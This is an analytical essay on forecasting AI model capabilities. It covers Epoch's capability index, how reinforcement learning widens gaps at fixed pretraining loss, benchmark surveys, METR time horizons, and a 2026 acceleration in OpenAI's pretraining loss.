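Here A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, k is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability, and S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together puts every model on one scale, even if no two models took exactly the same tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic's version adds internal benchmarks, according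 to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Models with similar scores on the index can score very differently on a particular test. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 nano, at high reasoning effort, an index score of 138.8 and a score of 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini, at medium effort, has an index score of 142.0 and a FrontierMath score of 19%.

In Epoch AI's figures, o3 scores 18 points higher than GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 3.1 scores 115.4 with 8 billion parameters and 129.0 with 405 billion. Meta trained both versions on about the same amount of text, so the larger one took roughly fifty times the compute and scored less than 14 points higher. This comparison is loose because individual scores can be off by several points, and because the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the scale, so a ten-point gain near the bottom may not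 mean the same as one near the top. But the 90% intervals for GPT-4o (124 to 131) and o3 (145 to 149) are far apart.

Equal loss doesn't prove equal pretraining compute, since a developer with a better method can reach the same loss with less compute. GPT-4o and o1 have identical loss probably because OpenAI trained both from one base model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of the company's models as modifications of one another, though OpenAI keeps secret which models were built from which.

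The Chinese developer DeepSeek has been more open. It built four models on the base model it released in December 2024, and their Epoch AI ratings differ by up to about nine points despite identical pretraining. The original chat model, DeepSeek-V3, has a rating of 133.1, and its March 2025 update has 137.1. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released a month after V3, has a rating of 139.7, and its May 2025 update has 142.0.

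GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores about ten points below it, so ranking models by loss puts the two in the wrong order. Better pretraining did help, since GPT-4.5 scores nine points above GPT-4o, a much smaller model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities "but not an upper bound." The lower bound holds only if post-training is competent.

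### How reinforcement learning creates the gap

OpenAI describes its o-series as trained "with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". A chain of thought is the working that a model writes before its answer. The basic procedure is simple:

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer or programming tasks with tests.
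2. The model writes many attempts at each problem, with full working.
3. The program marks every attempt right or wrong.
4. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
5. The improved model tries again, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem once in twenty attempts. In 64 attempts it will succeed about three times, and reinforcement learning can reinforce those successes. With more training, the model may eventually solve such problems nearly every time. If it never succeeds, a simple version of reinforcement learning has no correct attempts to learn from. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the model can already do after pretraining, though it can change how often the model succeeds by a large factor.

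None of this changes the base model's pretraining loss.

Training of this kind also makes long reasoning worthwhile. A solution with 200 steps, each 99% reliable, is correct only 13% of the time (0.99^200). If the model learns to fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, each step becomes 99.9% reliable and the whole solution is correct 82% of the time. GPT-2 scored lower on MATH when it wrote out its working, but a reasoning model can drop an approach that fails and start again.

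The gap is probably smaller for tasks that a program can't grade. Epoch AI notes that mathematics and programming are natural targets for reinforcement learning, and that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The index includes many tests of mathematics, programming and puzzles, so the 18 points may overstate the difference users would notice in tasks such as essay writing.

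The timing of the gains fits this explanation. After the first reasoning models appeared, the best index score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. But in a late-2026 comment in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger points out that only OpenAI's models accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's accelerated by a similar factor in late 2025. The blogger suspects that this second acceleration came from the same change in training, which Anthropic made later. Anthropic's coding agents may also have helped by then, and the public scores can't separate the two causes.

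Pachocki interprets post-training differently from Kaplan. He thinks the techniques that developers apply after pretraining are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. This is compatible with the figures for GPT-4o and o3. If GPT-4o's base model already had most of what o3 needed, then its loss was a fair measure of its potential, and the index measured how much of that potential OpenAI had learned to use at the time. But this view doesn't help a forecaster much unless they can tell in advance how much potential remains.

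### The results of December 2024

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. On FrontierMath, whose problems can take professional mathematicians hours or days, the best previous score was about 2%. o3 scored 25%, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an analysis by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

The other surprise came on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet created in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. Each puzzle uses a new rule, so memorized facts are little help.

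ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, checked o3 on problems it had not published:

| Setting | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 75.7% | About $26 |
| Higher compute (172 times as much) | 87.5% | About $4,500 |

These estimates are rough, because o3 had no public price at the time and ARC Prize revised its figures more than once. OpenAI had also prepared o3 for the test by training it on 75% of the public puzzles, as *Thoughts on OpenAI o3* (2024) points out. The unpublished puzzles have different rules, so this training couldn't supply the answers, but it would have taught o3 the format and general style.

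That result was far above the trend in past scores. According to ARC Prize, language models had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. A straight line through those two points would reach 75% in about 2080. Chollet had long argued that making language models larger would not solve the test, and he was close to right about pretraining alone. GPT-4.5 later scored about 10%, despite its lower loss.

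Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for one, had anticipated something similar. In June 2024, he had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method solved about half of a set of public puzzles. He then gave a 70% chance that a small team with a year, $10 million of compute and permission to train GPT-4o further could get it to outperform typical online workers. He was estimating how much an existing model could improve with more post-training and inference compute, neither of which an extrapolation from pretraining compute would have captured.

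The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was weaker than the one it had announced, or at least used less compute. Epoch AI measured the released model at about 10% on FrontierMath, using a somewhat different set of problems, and ARC Prize measured it at 53% on ARC-AGI at medium reasoning effort. A 2024 forecast of o3's score could have been right or wrong depending on which version counted.

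Both tests have since become much less useful for measuring the best models. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 90.5% on the first ARC-AGI test for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, at under $12 a puzzle, and OpenAI had reported about 40% on FrontierMath for GPT-5.2. ARC Prize has introduced a harder test, ARC-AGI-2. Epoch AI now lists the first version of FrontierMath as old, and also lists a second version and a harder set called Tier 4.

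These gains came with almost no improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5. The two models are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the measurements may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. That could hide some improvement over GPT-4, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

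### The best score that a given amount of compute has produced

A few famous models can't show how much ability usually varies at fixed pretraining compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 7,000 versions of openly available models from 2022 to 2026. They tested about 2,000 themselves and took scores for the rest from a public leaderboard. Researchers call a scaling law observational when they fit it, as here, to models other people have already trained. Such a law can cover far more models than any one laboratory could afford to train, but the models differ in much more than compute.

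For each model, they recorded the pretraining compute of the base model it came from and its score after post-training. Many developers may fine-tune the same base model, so a single amount of compute can have a whole column of scores above it on the graph. Instead of an average, Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve near the top of these columns:

q(C) = y₀ + L × S(a + β log₁₀ C)

Here y₀ is the lowest value the curve can take, L is how far it can rise above that, S is an S-curve from 0 to 1, and a and β set where and how steeply it rises. They fitted the 98th percentile rather than the highest score because outliers were common. About one model in fifty should therefore score above the curve. The fitting penalty counts a point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a point the same distance below (0.98 / 0.02 = 49).

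At 10^24 FLOP, about three times GPT-3's training compute, the curves give these scores:

| Benchmark | 98th-percentile score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (difficult tasks from BIG-bench) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest of MATH's five levels) | 54% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

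Performance on MATH for a given amount of training compute has risen. In 2022, the largest Minerva model, trained with about 2.6×10^24 FLOP, solved 34% of all MATH problems with one attempt each. A later model trained with less than half that compute solved 54% of the hardest problems.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether such a curve holds for later models. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three and checked it against models from the next period. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models that fell below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

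The 2% is a share of models, so it doesn't mean that the curve predicts scores to within two points. The test is also fairly lenient, because a curve passes if 4% of new models exceed it, twice the intended share, or if none do. Across all six benchmarks, the average error in this share was 2.2 points, compared with only 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The test also used only amounts of compute within the range that earlier models had covered, so it gives little evidence about what a much larger model could do.

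MATH Level 5 was the main exception. More new models exceeded its curve than intended, especially in the earliest comparison, and the limit kept rising over time. Instruction following showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. Leaked test questions could explain the rise in mathematics, but Zhang and colleagues checked leading models on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics contest, and found no clear evidence of leakage. Mathematics is also the area where automatic checking has made reinforcement learning easiest, so one would expect the limit to rise at fixed pretraining compute.

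Base models trained with more compute often scored worse than ones trained with less. The upper limit after post-training followed compute much more regularly. Part of this regularity comes from the method, since the curve can't fall under the formula used, and the best of many fine-tuned versions will be less erratic than a single base model. Still, the result is useful to a developer who can try many kinds of post-training and keep the best.

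Post-training helps more on some tasks than on others. Base models were close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and instruction following. So a forecast from pretraining compute should be more reliable for a test of knowledge than for a test of mathematics.

### What data and design explain

Post-training can't explain why some base models score lower than others trained with less compute. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), Liu, Bertsch and colleagues studied 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters, to see what besides scale affects performance. They recorded each model's size, number of training tokens, architectural details, and the share of its training text that came from web pages, books, code and other sources.

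Many developers had not published that last item, so Liu and colleagues generated 5,000 to 10,000 documents from each model with an empty prompt and sorted them by type. A forum user had used a similar method to estimate the share of chess in OpenAI's data. For models with published data, the estimated share of web text correlated closely with the true share (r = 0.92).

They then trained a program to predict benchmark scores, and tested it on models it had not seen. The table gives its average error in percentage points:

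| Benchmark | Always guessing the median score | Using size and tokens | Adding data and design |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

On the first three tests, size and tokens account for most of what the program could predict. But on HumanEval, which tests programming, scale removed only about a third of the error, and more than half of it remained even with all the information. Across all the benchmarks, data and design reduced the error that remained after scale by 3% to 28%.

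Models did best at language and programming combined when code made up roughly 15% to 25% of their training data. Those with a larger share of code were better at programming but worse at language. Models trained on more web text scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. These are correlations among models that differ in many other ways, although controlled experiments had already found that adding code helps with reasoning.

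This is weaker evidence about the future than about the past. The program can predict scores only for models within the range it was trained on, not for larger ones. It also takes size and token count as separate inputs, which provide more information than training compute, since compute depends only on their product. Liu and colleagues left out MATH because few base models scored above zero on it, so their prediction errors don't cover the kind of ability that has changed most with post-training.

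### Would counting all the compute help?

One possible objection is that these comparisons count only pretraining compute. GPT-4o and o3 may have used the same amount of it, but o3 also went through a great deal of reinforcement learning and uses far more compute on each answer. Ability might again follow compute if forecasters included these as well.

OpenAI's results give the reply some support. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published graphs showing that accuracy on a mathematics contest rose steadily with the logarithm of both reinforcement-learning compute and inference compute. It later reported that it had used about ten times as much of both for o3 and that performance was still improving. Within a single training method, then, more compute brings fairly regular gains, as it does in pretraining.

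But GPT-4o, o1 and o3 don't fall on one curve when ability is plotted against total training compute. Let P be the compute used to pretrain their common base model, assuming they share one, and r the compute used for o1's reinforcement learning. The totals are then P for GPT-4o, P + r for o1 and P + 10r for o3. Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points from GPT-4o to o1 and by 4 from o1 to o3. If r was a tenth of P, the first step increased total compute by only 10% and the second by 82%. The first step was the smaller proportional increase for any r below 8P, and it is hard to believe that a first reasoning model used more than that. The smaller proportional increase in compute produced the larger gain because OpenAI had started using a new kind of training.

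In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP of total compute each, in some cases much less, and that these included models that had advanced the state of the art. He clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

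Meta used 3.8×10^25 FLOP to pretrain the largest Llama 3.1, so a Claude model pretrained with less than 10^26 FLOP used at most 2.6 times as much. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.6, which Epoch AI rates 26 points above that Llama, is below 10^26 FLOP. Making Llama 2 ten times larger, with the same training text, raised its score by 15 points. At that generous rate, 2.6 times the compute would add about 6 points. If Nesov is right about Opus 4.6, the other 20 points came from something other than pretraining compute.

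IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers total training compute a much worse guide to ability than pretraining loss, and thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Kaplan and McCandlish are listed first on the 2020 paper on scaling laws, so neither is likely to underrate compute. However, Nesov points out that Anthropic's claim covers only "most" of this year's Claude models. The strongest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and if so, compute may still separate Anthropic's best models from the rest.

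It is also unclear what the total should include. Kaplan notes that Anthropic still needs enormous amounts of compute for experiments and generating synthetic training data. When a small model learns from text written by a larger one, it benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own training run. The same is true of the chess networks that relied on Stockfish and Leela. Including the compute used to produce all the training data might make the total a better predictor, but outsiders couldn't calculate it, and even a developer would have to decide how to divide a large model's compute among all the models that learned from it.

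Inference compute is easier to measure, but it depends on how someone uses a model. On ARC-AGI, using 172 times as much raised o3's score by 12 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. A forecaster could reasonably have used that rate to predict o3's score with a different amount of compute, but it would have been badly wrong for the next model. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 3 points higher than o3's best result, at less than a three-hundredth of the estimated cost per puzzle.

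## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 made from recent trends

Forecasters who know a model's pretraining compute still have to guess how much post-training will add, so many now leave compute out and extend the trend in recent scores over time. If compute, training methods and elicitation together have raised scores at a steady rate, a forecaster doesn't need to know how much each contributed. But even an accurate forecast of this kind doesn't show what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do. The method can also fail when the pace changes or when there are no earlier scores to extend.

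### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. The survey drew 421 respondents, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time (after o3) | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
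| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

Some starting scores changed because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a model is given to improve, and 1 is the score of human experts.

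The forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard and did not extend the trend in scores. Others expected developers to withhold high scores, since a model that does well at security competitions might also help with cyberattacks.

Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that programming suits reasoning models, that developers work hard to raise their scores on this test, and that scores usually climb fast in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and is puzzled that the score stopped at 81%. Faulty questions probably affect only 5% to 10% of the test, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. The forecast was also less impressive than it looks, because assuming no progress after o3 would have given a prediction only 9 points too low.

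A model can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. Respondents who gave low forecasts thought it required a model to understand what was on the screen, which language models do poorly. Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close, but the corrected figure is 72.6%, which doubles the forecast's error. OSWorld's developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

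The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because two errors canceled out. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterward. Epoch AI's reviewer also overestimated progress. The reviewer thought a forecast as high as 75% was reasonable because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, but those levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems a model could solve.

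### Well-informed people or a good method?

These forecasts were much better than those for MATH and MMLU in the 2022 tournament, perhaps partly because of who answered. Most respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. People with such views might forecast well in a year of rapid progress, whatever their method.

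Epoch AI checked this by comparing respondents who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. Those who expected them later predicted the benchmark results slightly better, with an average score of 0.059 against −0.014, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39). So the respondents who were more optimistic about AI were not more accurate. The comparison can't rule out a benefit from following AI closely, because both groups did. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament, by contrast, may not have heard about Minerva.

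Optimism also hurt on some questions. Staff of the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the organization reports that three of them finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did well on Cybench, where progress beat the median forecast, but each lost most ground by predicting too much progress on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. (The organization and AI Digest have since run a similar survey about the end of 2026.)

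There is some evidence that the method mattered. The outcome on RE-Bench fell between 0.9 and 1.2, and respondents whose forecasts were in that range tended to rely more on past rates of improvement than those who forecast higher or lower. However, only a few dozen people explained their reasoning. Recent scores were also more plentiful than in 2021, when the best published score on MATH came from the paper that introduced the test.

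Respondents were also realistic about their uncertainty on the benchmarks. Their 80% intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Fewer than half of the respondents gave usable intervals. They did worse at forecasting the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the intervals contained it.

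### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, turned extrapolation by date into an explicit procedure. They wanted to forecast the performance of agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The procedure replaces pretraining loss with a general measure of ability:

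1. Take the best models at each date and fit a straight line to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. This gives a predicted Elo rating for the best model at a future date.
2. Fit an S-curve relating models' Elo ratings to their scores on a benchmark, and read off the score at the predicted rating.

In symbols,

rating = c × date + d

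score = S(e × rating + f)

where c, d, e and f come from the fits.

They first back-tested six versions of the method on 38 models and six older benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points:

| Measure used in between | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
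| Summary of other benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the best forecasts for the top models, but only when it was used to predict a measure of general ability, which was then used to predict scores. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models, compute worked better, with an error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6 for release date. That makes sense, because developers release small and large models in the same month. Among the top models, a later release date usually means better algorithms as well as more compute, and compute alone doesn't account for the algorithms. However, there were few top models to test, and some of the test periods lasted only two months.

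Pimpale and colleagues then made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from a simple setup, in which they gave the model only a command line, Python and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecast also used the best public results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple setup, while the best public system built on it solved 62%.

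| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | AI Digest median | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecasts were about as accurate as the survey and were wrong in the same directions. The low-elicitation forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench can't fairly be scored against these results, because the results came from systems designed to do as well as possible.

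The RE-Bench forecast greatly underestimated progress. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts around December 2026, and one did so at least a year earlier. Their 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, included the actual date but was too wide to be of much use. They had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because nearly all their data came from models without reasoning training. The RE-Bench results also came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which had put little effort into getting the best performance out of them.

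### Time horizons

METR has tried to get around the saturation of benchmarks by rating the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR fits an S-curve to each model's results, which one can write as

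chance of success = S(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread (tdo, 2025), gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. With these figures, the formula gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

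A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents succeed, they usually finish much faster than people. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic grading. The human times come from skilled people new to the project, who would take longer than someone already familiar with it.

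Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had earlier seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 fell well short.

*AI 2027* also forecast faster progress for 2025 than occurred. According to commenters in tdo's thread, its curves reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year and a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August. The best SWE-bench Verified score that August was 75%, and the best 80% horizon was still only an hour and a half in April 2026. A steady exponential fit 2025 better than an accelerating one.

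In 2026, forecasts based on the steady trend soon looked too low. Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% interval from about 15 to 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

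The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR (2026) called even its expanded task set "now nearly saturated", and later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, METR announced a new set of tasks that adds much longer and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

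A working week is about 40 hours. If the time horizon had doubled every 210 days from Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025, it would have reached about 13 hours by Astra's release. Doubling every 135 days would have brought it to 21. Progress seems to have been faster than even the 2025 trend, though METR changed its tasks in between. Forty hours is at the top of Cotra's January interval and far below the March forecast. The year isn't over and developers have released newer models since, but Cotra may have overreacted to one striking result, as many FrontierMath forecasters did after o3.

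The pace may be faster partly because AI is contributing to AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the speedup to AI doing research, though with wide uncertainty. If METR is right, forecasts that extend older trends by date will tend to be too low.

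### Horizons in real work

Time horizons overstate the length of the tasks that models can complete in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated METR horizons with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* figures were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

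OpenAI's figures also show a large gap at 50% success. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, compared with Astra's 40 hours on METR's tasks.

This is consistent with METR's trend, which describes well-specified tasks with clear criteria for success. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its November update also included tasks that require more judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.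 A forecaster who correctly predicted a 40-hour horizon could still be badly wrong about how much research a model can do.

### The expert panel

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. AI progress has already exceeded some of the panel's forecasts for 2026.

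In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score AI models would get on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The miss looks larger because the test was small. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that there were only 15 hard problems, so 14% meant about two and 33% meant five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that any model had solved. That is a good reason not to treat the result as a huge leap in ability, but a forecast of the best single model's score should have allowed for it.

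In April and May 2026, the panel predicted what the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

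The panel's forecasts almost exactly match the old trend. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, the old doubling time of 210 days gives 3.5 hours at the end of December, while the 2025 doubling time of 135 days gives 5.6 hours. If the ratio of GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is already about 7 hours. The median expert gave only an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030.

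### Events without a trend

Trends are less helpful for predicting whether a model will do something for the first time. AI Digest asked respondents whether OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" in 2025 for the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The median probability was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many respondents doubted that models could give much practical help to people with only basic training. Respondents could extrapolate benchmark scores, but they had no established way to convert those scores into a level of risk.

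The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel reportedly gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. There are seven of these mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved when the panel began. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. People dispute who deserves credit for the method, but substantial help from AI was enough to meet the forecast's condition.

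This result alone doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated, but the timing makes the miss worse. If the 20% is spread evenly from the panel's first survey to the end of 2030, only about 5% falls before OpenAI's announcement. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would presumably have put even less of the probability that early.

Extending the 2025 trend in FrontierMath scores would have predicted a much lower score than models reached in 2026. The best score rose by about 17 points in 2025 after o3's announcement, and another 17 points would have brought it to 57% by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of the test that September, according to Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

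Even a correct forecast of that FrontierMath score would not have been enough to predict when AI would settle whether the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds. FrontierMath's problems have known answers, but nobody knew the answer to this one or how long a proof would take to find. The date also depended on when a company would choose to put thousands of agents to work on it.

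## Pretraining loss in 2026: a trend that broke

Extending a recent trend works until the pace changes, and in 2026 the pace changed for pretraining loss. Loss had been the predictable quantity, and OpenAI forecast it almost exactly for GPT-4. But hardly anyone outside OpenAI expected the company's loss to start falling several times faster after nearly three flat years.

### The plateau after GPT-4.5

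OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people concluded from it that pretraining had reached a plateau. The model was much larger than GPT-4o but only modestly better, and two months later o3 outperformed it with a weaker base model. Reinforcement learning was clearly producing large gains, and GPT-4.5 was the only OpenAI release since GPT-4 that seemed to benefit much from a bigger pretraining run.

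The losses OpenAI later published support part of this view. Loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.876 for GPT-4.5 over almost two years, and the loss for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was again close to GPT-4's.

A flat curve could mean that more pretraining had stopped helping, or that OpenAI had not done much more of it. Some observers argued in 2025 that developers were getting more improvement for their money from post-training, and that they lacked the hardware to serve much larger models cheaply. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka held that pretraining was still improving but had become boring. Nobody outside the companies could check in 2025, because the leading developers kept their losses secret. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Raschka treats OpenAI's figures as confirmation of his view.

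### Thirteen models on one piece of code

In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of the values. The last column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token.

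| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

METR fitted two connected straight lines to these losses by release date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

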